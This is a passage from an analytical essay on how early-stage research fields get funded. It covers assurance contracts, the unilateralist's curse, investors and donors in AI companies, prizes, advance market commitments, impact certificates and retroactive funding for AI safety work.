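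Shared grant rounds go further, because several funders consider the same applications together and can see when a good one is already funded. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 main round for Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz used twelve part-time recommenders on three tracks and backed 114 organisations. The round was hard to control. The organisers expected one track to distribute $2 million to $4 million, but it ended with $31 million. The chief executive of the company that runs the process said it had caused confusion and delays, and that some applications the evaluators had endorsed did not advance. Lightcone Commons charges 5 per cent on top of its grants, or about $2 million on a $45 million round, which is cheap if it spares several foundations from investigating the same applicants.

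Projects that need small grants can't always wait for a funding round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also gives about 40 people, whom it calls Speculators, budgets of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each for quick grants. Lightcone Commons lets some people make immediate grants and repays them from the next round if that round funds the same project. This is a small version of payment after the fact.

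These arrangements help donors who already want to cooperate. The economist Alex Tabarrok proposed a contract for those who would rather let others pay. Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) contains his simplest example. Ten people would each gain $100 from something that costs $800. An organiser asks each to pledge $80 and promises to go ahead only if all ten do. So far this is an ordinary conditional pledge, like those on crowdfunding sites. Tabarrok's addition is that, if anyone holds back, the organiser returns the pledges and pays a $5 bonus to everyone who made one. Each person then faces these results:

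| | All nine others pledge | Someone else holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge | 100 − 80 = 20 | 5 |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 |

Pledging is better in both columns, so everyone should pledge, and the organiser never has to pay the bonus. Without the bonus, the 5 becomes 0. Anyone who expects another person to hold back then has no reason to pledge, so the project can fail because people expect it to. The ten firms in the earlier example, each with $4 million to gain from a $10 million test, could use the same contract with pledges of $1 million each.

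The contract works this well only if the organiser knows what the project is worth to each person. *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) also considers people whose valuations are private and equally likely to be anywhere between zero and some maximum. With many such people, a profit-maximising organiser chooses terms under which the project goes ahead only half the time, and the bonus has to be about as large as the pledge.

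The profit is small too. If 100 donors each valued a field at anywhere from nothing to $1 million, it would be worth about $50 million to them together. Tabarrok's formula gives the organiser an expected profit of only about $2 million before paying for the field, so a field that cost $10 million would rarely get started without a subsidy. The post *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* also expresses doubt that such contracts can raise much money when it is hard to identify many people who value the good at more than some minimum amount.

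Tabarrok reports in *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) that refund bonuses have worked in laboratory experiments he ran with the economists Tim Cason and Robertas Zubrickas. But a foundation would be a less convincing organiser of such a contract than a profit-seeking company. The contract depends on the organiser being willing to cancel a worthwhile project because one person held back. A foundation that counts everyone's benefit would be tempted to go ahead one pledge short and cover the difference, and potential donors would know this.

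### When the most optimistic funder is wrong

If any one of several funders can start a field, it starts as soon as the most optimistic of them decides to pay. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this can produce too many projects even when everyone cares only about the common good. In its model, each person estimates a project's value with some random error and acts if the estimate is above zero. If the true value is one standard deviation of that error below zero, a single person would wrongly go ahead 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one person does so is about 50 per cent with four people and 82 per cent with ten.

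People who know this can ask for a higher estimate before they act. Bostrom and colleagues calculated the best bar for a case in which good and bad projects are equally common and most are near zero. It is 0 for one person, 0.54 for two and 1 for four. The effect of the bar on four funders, worked out from the same model, is large:

| Lowest estimate on which each funder will act | Chance that a field worth −1 gets funded | Chance that a field worth +1 gets funded |
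|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 9% | 94% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 50% |

Under-provision and the curse are therefore opposite errors in where funders set the bar. Funders who doubt unfamiliar subjects, fear embarrassment or wait for others behave as if their bar were too high, as in the bottom row. Eager funders who ignore one another are in the top row. Lowering the bar from 2 to 1 raises the chance of funding a good field by 44 percentage points and the chance of funding a bad one by 8. If a good field does as much good as a bad one does harm, that is worth doing unless bad candidates outnumber good ones by more than five to one. Lowering the bar from 1 to 0 adds only 6 points for good fields and 41 for bad ones, so it is worth doing only when good candidates are nearly seven times as common as bad ones.

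For most new research fields, the bottom row looks closer to the truth. Weaver's biophysics and early AI safety research both struggled to find funders. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues more generally that loyalty, punishment and lack of money already hold people back from acting alone, so a rule that favours conformity would hold them back further. Bostrom and colleagues concede that such a rule might not have made history better. They also suggest that science now rewards originality so strongly that the old bias against acting alone may have disappeared. That may be true of individual scientists, but the evidence on citations and NIH grants suggests that their funders are still cautious about very new ideas.

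A failed field also tends to do little harm. If a centre for a new branch of history closes after ten years, its donors have lost their money and its staff some of their time. The curse matters much more when the harm would fall on other people and nobody could undo it. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of gene drives, which spread an altered gene through a wild population. One laboratory could release such an organism, or publish the method, even if all the others thought it unwise. Some critics have a similar concern about Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, because it may have helped speed up a dangerous race.

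Early funders can do subtler damage by setting a field's direction poorly. *we need unhobbled donors* lists the power to set that direction among the advantages of giving first, but it is an advantage only if the first donor has good judgement, because advocates who start badly can turn neighbouring scientists against a subject for decades.

A donor can often tell whether other funders' refusals are a warning by asking why they refused. If they said that the subject was outside their remit, or that their trustees would find it odd, their refusals are weak evidence about its value. If several well-informed funders looked closely and thought it dangerous, the donor should assume that its own estimate of the subject's value is probably the highest of the group and therefore probably too high. The donor can use the same conversations to estimate what others would have paid.

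Some shared grant rounds already include a check of this kind. In 2026 the organisers of the Survival and Flourishing Fund invited nine outside organisations to advise, without a veto, on 30 to 35 proposed grants whose benefits and harms people were debating. The fund guarantees that it will consider an application in its next round if just one Speculator is enthusiastic about it, which is a good way to find odd ideas that deserve money. But if all 40 Speculators independently judged a project whose true value was −1, and none set a higher bar, there would be a 99.9 per cent chance that at least one would approve it.

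Bostrom and colleagues suggest a majority vote as one possible remedy, but warn that it might favour approval if only those able to act take part, because people who thought an idea was bad may never have developed the means to pursue it. For a risky field, a fairer panel would include specialists who chose not to work on it.

Researchers can also pause a field themselves. In mid-1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms until they could discuss the dangers. They met at Asilomar in California in February 1975, agreed on safety guidelines and resumed work after a pause of less than a year.

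## What can an investor in a young field keep, and can others be made to pay?

In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, developed the gene-splicing method that microbiologists agreed to pause the following year. Their universities patented it, and by the time the patents expired in 1997, 468 companies had paid about $255 million for licences. Those companies had sold products worth roughly $35 billion, so the universities collected about 0.7 per cent of sales. The universities kept the fees, although public agencies and charities had paid for much of the research.

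### What stays with an investor and what escapes

A patent covers one invention for about twenty years. Shares are broader, because their owner gains from whatever the company later does, including things nobody had planned at the time of the investment. A company also has a head start over its rivals, though it can be short. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI kept the method secret, but the release showed competitors that such a model could be built. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek published a comparable model and an account of how to train it.

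The benefits of training are the hardest for an investor to keep, because trained people can leave. California, where many AI companies are based, doesn't enforce contracts that bar employees from joining a rival. Openly published results are meant for anyone to use, including people who didn't fund them.

How much an investor needs to keep depends on how long it has to wait. Take the earlier test of a new field, which costs $10 million and has a 20 per cent chance of producing benefits worth $200 million, and suppose the benefits arrive after ten years. An investor who wants 7 per cent a year must collect a fraction f of them, where

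0.2 × f × 200 = 10 × 1.07¹⁰

This makes f about 49 per cent. Investors in start-ups usually hope for much more than 7 per cent, because so many start-ups fall short of their plans. An investor who wanted 20 per cent a year would need 155 per cent of the benefits, which no patent or shareholding could provide.

In *Venture Capital's Role in Financing Innovation*, Josh Lerner and Ramana Nanda (2020) reach a similar view from the industry's record. Venture capitalists invest in young companies through funds that must normally return their clients' money in about ten years. Lerner and Nanda accept that these funds have backed some of the world's most influential firms, but argue that only a very narrow band of innovations suits them. Software fits well because a small team can find out cheaply and quickly whether people want a product, while new materials and energy sources fit badly. Lerner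 and Nanda also worry that a fairly small number of investors hold much of the money and so shape the direction of radical new technology.

### The pioneer gap

*From Blueprint to Scale* (Koh, Karamchandani and Katz, 2012) found that few impact investors would fund the early stages of businesses that sell to poor people, even though these investors say they want social good as well as profit and might be expected to go where venture capitalists won't. It called this the "pioneer gap". A pioneer has to develop a business model, prove that it works, and often teach customers and suppliers about a product they have never seen. Later firms can copy the model and sell to the same customers, as in Hausmann and Rodrik's story about cut flowers.

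Koh and his co-authors wanted philanthropists to fill the gap with grants to the pioneering firms. They also recommended paying for conditions that help every firm in a market, which is easier to justify because a gift to one company may just enrich its owners. Omidyar Network, the philanthropic investment firm of eBay's founder, had already tried this in microfinance. According to *The Distortion Risk in Impact Investing*, in Stanford Social Innovation Review, it had put more than $100 million since 2004 into 26 microfinance organisations, 12 for-profit and 14 non-profit. About half went to lenders and the rest to shared infrastructure, such as a platform for exchanging information and a service that reduced lenders' currency risk. The industry went on to reach more than 150 million customers.

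Omidyar Network's staff were sure that grants had been crucial to this, but they were describing their own strategy. Monitor, a consulting firm, published *From Blueprint to Scale* with Acumen, which invests in businesses of this kind and would benefit if charities shared the risk. And some of the investors who stayed away may have correctly expected the businesses to lose money.

### A Canadian charity and neural networks

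The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) is a charity, funded largely by governments, that pays scientists to work together while they keep their university posts. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton was a member of its first programme, which began in 1983 and covered artificial intelligence and robotics. Hinton was convinced that neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the strength of many simple connections, would eventually work well, but most of his colleagues weren't. According to CIFAR (2024), he and others, including Yoshua Bengio and David Fleet, successfully proposed a programme on neural networks in 2004. *Turing Award honours CIFAR’s ‘pioneers of AI’* (Farrow, 2019) reports that Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun, who also joined the programme, later shared computing's most prestigious prize.

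*AI in Canada* puts the programme's cost at about C$1 million a year, but the same website elsewhere gives C$10 million. The two figures would agree if the second were a ten-year total. If both were annual, the programme would have cost between C$8 million and C$80 million over the eight years to 2012.

In 2012 Hinton and two of his students entered a neural network in an annual contest to label photographs. Its error rate was 15.3 per cent, compared with 26.2 per cent for the next best entry. Google bought the three men's new company the following year for a reported $44 million. In April 2015, *How Toronto professor Geoffrey Hinton revolutionized artificial intelligence* (Siegel, 2015) described a "$400-million boost from Google" to neural-network research, probably referring to Google's purchase of the British company DeepMind. Even on the higher estimate, CIFAR had spent much less than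 that over eight years, and it owned no part of either company.

The companies mainly paid for people. Arora and his colleagues found the same among American firms, which gained far more from newly trained PhDs than from published papers. CIFAR did gain in reputation. In 2017 the Canadian government chose it to run a C$125 million national AI strategy, and CIFAR's *Our story* lists modern AI first among its successes.

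In its own accounts, CIFAR naturally stresses the part it played. The 2012 result also depended on graphics chips that Nvidia had developed for video games, and on a huge collection of labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li's group had assembled in the United States. A Swiss laboratory outside the programme had already won image-recognition contests in 2011 with neural networks on graphics chips. So neural networks would very likely have succeeded anyway, perhaps a few years later. That delay would still have cost the companies far more than C$80 million, so any of the large technology firms could have afforded to fund the programme in 2004. None did, and free riding can't be the main reason, because most experts then doubted that the approach would work.

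### Donors who bought shares in AI companies

Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna backed two AI companies early. They donated $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, and Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that neither they nor their foundation owns any of the company. In 2021 Moskovitz bought shares in Anthropic as part of a $124 million funding round. Forbes estimated the stake at $500 million in mid-November 2025. Tuna said they had invested "before it was obvious that these [AI] labs would make money".

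They had moved the shares into a non-profit vehicle early that year so that any large gain would go to philanthropy. Anthropic was worth $380 billion in February 2026 and $1.3 trillion at the end of its first day on the stock market in November. If the vehicle kept all the shares, they are probably now worth at least $1.7 billion, minus dilution from the new shares Anthropic issued. All the major funders of AI safety together expect to give about that much this year.

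Jaan Tallinn led the same 2021 round, and Macroscopic, then called the Center for Emerging Risk Research, also took part. So some early funders of AI safety research have shared in later gains, but those gains came from a company that sells AI models. Paying for MIRI's or FHI's research in 2014 gave a funder no asset that could rise in price, however useful the ideas turned out to be. Buying the shares also helped Anthropic build more powerful AI, which raises the same objection as the grant to OpenAI.

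Investors will now pay for AI research long before there is a product. *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026) cites a count by The Economist of 29 new laboratories that raised $23 billion within two years. At most ten had anything on sale, and only slightly more than half had published any code. Safe Superintelligence, founded by Ilya Sutskever, one of Hinton's two students from the 2012 contest, has raised $8 billion. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, raised $2 billion. If the $23 billion includes both sums, these two laboratories account for 43 per cent of it.

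These investments suggest that investors don't always avoid distant research, but investors don't need to wait ten years for a return if they can sell their shares earlier to someone more optimistic. Safe Superintelligence reached a reported valuation of $32 billion before it had sold a product, so its first investors could in principle have made a large profit by selling their shares. Selling early works only while investors as a group are excited about a subject, and few new research fields excite them.

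Very little of the $23 billion funds AI safety research. Safe Superintelligence says safety and capability belong to one product, and some of its research may well help other companies' models behave better. But its investors would lose part of their advantage if it published that research. They have the most reason to pay for safety work that makes a particular model easier to sell, and the least to pay for tests that any company could use.

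Several AI safety funders therefore both give grants and invest. Manifund lists two examples, Macroscopic and Halcyon Futures. Macroscopic gives grants of $100,000 to $15 million and also invests for profit in its areas of interest. Halcyon, an incubator, offers grants of up to $500,000 to people changing career and up to $3 million to new non-profits, and invests up to $5 million in companies, "and sometimes much more". Halcyon says it has helped 30 new organisations, which later raised $500 million from others. The average is almost $17 million each, but one or two large companies could make up most of the total, and some would have raised the money without Halcyon's help.

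A fund that can make both grants and investments can pick whichever suits the work. An evaluation method that everyone should use needs a grant, while a security product with paying customers can be funded with an investment. Staff may come to prefer projects that could return money, because profits are much easier to measure than a field's progress.

### Why Coefficient Giving gives its shares away

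Coefficient Giving thinks some of the most important AI safety and biosecurity work happens at for-profit companies, and it expects to invest in several over the coming years. According to Manifund, these investments should total hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027. In October 2026, Coefficient Giving announced that by default it would donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, which buys mosquito nets, as soon as it received them. Neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures would keep a financial interest.

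Coefficient Giving said it was committing the equity to keep its AI policy work "credibly independent", according to Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). If it owned part of a company that audits AI models while paying campaigners to call for compulsory audits, opponents could say the campaign was meant to raise the value of its shares, and that would be hard to disprove. A malaria charity is a convenient owner because it doesn't take part in arguments about AI policy and can use a great deal of money. The foundation has raised $1.14 billion in its history and says it could spend $4 billion to $5 billion of new funding over six years.

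The obvious cost is that any profits can't pay for more AI safety research. If Coefficient Giving invested $300 million and the shares tripled, $900 million would go to mosquito nets instead. But it already planned to spend heavily on malaria. *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid 2026) sets aside $2 billion for malaria over those two years. Once the shares turned into cash, Coefficient Giving could cut its own malaria grants by the same amount and spend the savings on AI safety. The policy would then cost it almost nothing.

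It would then also protect less, because Coefficient Giving would again be better off whenever the shares rose. The policy makes Coefficient Giving independent only to the extent that its malaria giving ignores the value of the shares. So far there is no sign of a cut. The $2 billion came five weeks after the announcement and was an increase. The charity bears the risk that the shares turn out to be worthless, and says the gift will produce no cash for some time.

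The policy also doesn't cover every link between the funder and the industry. Moskovitz bought his Anthropic stake with his own money, and unless the non-profit vehicle has sold it, his philanthropy still gains when Anthropic's value rises.

### Payment after the fact

Even if an early funder can't own a field, the people who gain from it later could repay the cost. Some of them plan to give money away. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic has pledged 5 per cent of its shares, worth about $65 billion at the first day's closing price, to a fund inside the company. Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* reported that when Anthropic announced the fund, it hadn't settled how the fund would be governed or who would benefit, though it ruled out lobbying and political giving.

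Nobody in 2004 could have expected this gift, so it can't have encouraged anyone to fund neural networks. Only a payment that early backers expect can do that. Suppose a payer promises to reward whoever funds the $10 million test, if it succeeds. Backers who want 7 per cent a year will accept only if the reward R satisfies

0.2 × b × R ≥ 10 × 1.07ᵗ

where b is the chance, in their judgement, that the payer will keep its word, and t is the wait in years. The smallest reward that would persuade them, in millions of dollars, is:

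| Chance that the payer keeps its word | Reward paid at once | Reward paid after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 | 98 |
| 80% | 63 | 123 |
| 50% | 100 | 197 |
| 25% | 200 | 393 |

The field is worth $200 million if it succeeds. If backers must wait ten years to be paid and think there is a 50% chance the promise will be kept, they would need to be promised almost all of that. No sensible amount would persuade more doubtful backers. Backers have good reason to doubt, because once the field exists, the payer already has what it wanted and could spend the money on something else.

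A payer that always keeps its word must still offer more if backers doubt it will pay. If they see a 50 per cent chance of being paid, the payer spends twice as much for each success as it would by giving $10 million to each candidate field itself. Paying afterwards is then worth it only if the backers are at least twice as good at picking fields as the payer is. They might be, since they would lose their own money on bad ones.

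### Prizes

A prize goes to the first or best team to meet a condition the sponsor set in advance. The Ansari X Prize offered $10 million for the first private spacecraft with room for three people to reach an altitude of 100 kilometres twice within two weeks. Twenty-six teams entered and together spent more than $100 million. The winner, in October 2004, was SpaceShipOne, on which Paul Allen, who also paid for the telescope array, had spent over $20 million.

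The sponsor didn't have the $10 million when it announced the prize, so it bought an insurance policy that would pay out if anyone won before the end of 2004. The teams then had to trust only the insurer to pay the prize.

The prize drew in spending worth ten times its value, but the winner's backer spent more than the prize paid, and 25 teams got nothing. Such a contest suits rich enthusiasts better than cautious investors. A sponsor also has to describe the goal precisely, which is much easier for a spacecraft than for a new research field such as molecular biology, for which Warren Weaver couldn't have written prize rules in 1932.

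Tallinn's prize for AI companies that inspect each other's security, worth $5 million to $20 million, is meant to reduce these difficulties. Applicants can ask in advance whether an inspection would qualify. The Survival and Flourishing Fund will also consider grants to cover the cost of preparing an inspection, which makes the prize partly an ordinary grant programme.

### Promises to buy

In an advance market commitment, donors sign a contract to buy a product at a set price if someone makes it. Governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion this way for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of pneumonia in children. A manufacturer that promised to supply a share of the 200 million doses a year meant for poor countries earned the same share of the $1.5 billion. It received the money as a top-up of $3.50 on each early dose, and then had to keep selling at $3.50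 or less.

Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder (2020) report in *Advance Market Commitments* that the scheme had led to three vaccines, which had reached more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. Manufacturers could trust that they would be paid because the commitment was a legal contract and the World Bank backed the donors' pledges.

But pneumococcal vaccines already existed or were in late-stage trials when the donors made their promise. The money mostly led companies to build factories and sell cheaply to poor countries, which was valuable but didn't test whether such a promise can start research. The donors had also considered a malaria vaccine, which was much further from success, but chose the easier case for their pilot.

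A later scheme is closer to the case of a young field. In 2022 Stripe, Alphabet, Shopify, Meta and McKinsey set up Frontier and promised to spend $925 million by 2030 on removing carbon dioxide from the air. Companies that are ready to build plants get contracts that pay on delivery, but Frontier pays the youngest companies in advance, because they can't borrow against a payment that depends on their success. Even a believable promise to buy may therefore need grants or investors alongside it.

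### Impact certificates

Impact certificates are meant to attract such investors to charitable work. Someone planning a project issues a certificate that represents its good effects. Investors buy shares of the certificate while the outcome is uncertain, and their money funds the project. If the project succeeds, a philanthropist buys the certificate for what the good was worth, and the investors keep the difference. An early funder of a field would then own something that could rise in price.

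Trials so far have been tiny. In 2023 the blogger Scott Alexander and Manifund ran a $20,000 round for forecasting projects, with Alexander as the intended final buyer. A round that size could test the procedure, but not whether investors would risk millions.

A British scheme tried the same idea with larger sums and an ordinary contract. In 2010, 17 investors put up £5 million to help prisoners leaving Peterborough jail after short sentences. The government and a lottery fund agreed to repay them with a profit if the prisoners reoffended at least 7.5 per cent less than similar prisoners elsewhere. The government later reorganised its probation service and cut the scheme short, but reoffending was 9 per cent lower, and in 2017 the investors got their money back with a return of about 3 per cent a year. Investors in a new research field would have to wait longer, and a field has no measure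 like the reoffending rate that both sides could agree on.

Certificates can also reward harmful projects, because their price can't fall below zero. Contracts with a fixed goal mostly avoid this problem. Suppose a project has an even chance of doing 10 units of good or 20 units of harm. On average it does 5 units of harm, but an investor can expect to receive 0.5 × 10 = 5 units of payment, because nobody makes the investor pay for the harm. A market like this would reward the projects that the unilateralist's curse makes dangerous, unless the final buyers refused to pay for reckless work even when it turned out well.

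Buyers' staff could have a conflict of interest too. A grant officer who owned an impact certificate could raise its value by recommending that their employer buy it. Coefficient Giving's internal rules on personal investments cover impact certificates, along with individual stocks and prediction-market bets.

### Retroactive funding

Retroactive funding means paying for work after it has proved useful, so the payer only has to judge what has already happened. It needs no certificate, and it suits research better than a prize does because it sets no goal in advance.

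Optimism, a network built on top of Ethereum, has tried rewarding past work on the largest scale. It began with $1 million for 58 projects in 2021, and later gave 10 million of its own tokens to 195 projects and 30 million to 501. Because it had paid before, people could reasonably expect it to pay again. But the rewards went mainly to software that its own users needed, so Optimism had a selfish reason to continue. Early backers of a project received something only if they had arranged to share its reward.

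In AI safety, the Corrigibility Research Fund paid $27,000 for existing research in July 2026 and another $48,000 in September, and it hopes to pay more than $60,000 in December. The first payment can't have caused the work it rewarded, but it may encourage more. The payments would have to grow enormously before anyone would finance a group of researchers in the hope of receiving a share of the money.

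A wealthy payer can disappear, as FTX did. A backer who funded a project in early 2022, expecting the FTX fund to repay it a year later, would have received nothing. The most likely payers now are people with shares in AI companies, and their wealth is also uncertain. The Anthropic founders' pledges were worth $37.8 billion at the February valuation, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*, and about three times that in November, but their value could fall as fast.

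In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), Manifund's founder, Austin Chen, asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose 80 per cent of their value within two years. One respondent cited an estimate of 10 per cent from Anthropic's model Claude, but would have guessed higher. If the risk stayed at 10 per cent in every two-year period, the chance of at least one such crash in ten years would be about 41 per cent (1 − 0.9⁵). A payer might still keep its promise after a crash, but backers would be unwise to count on that.

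A payer could remove most of this doubt by selling the shares at the start and putting the cash in a separate account. For the $10 million test, that means locking up about $50 million today to guarantee $98 million in ten years, with an 80 per cent chance that the money will never be needed. Insurance, which the X Prize used, would tie up less money. An insurer who also put the chance of success at 20 per cent would want about $10 million now plus a margin, which is slightly more than paying for the test directly.
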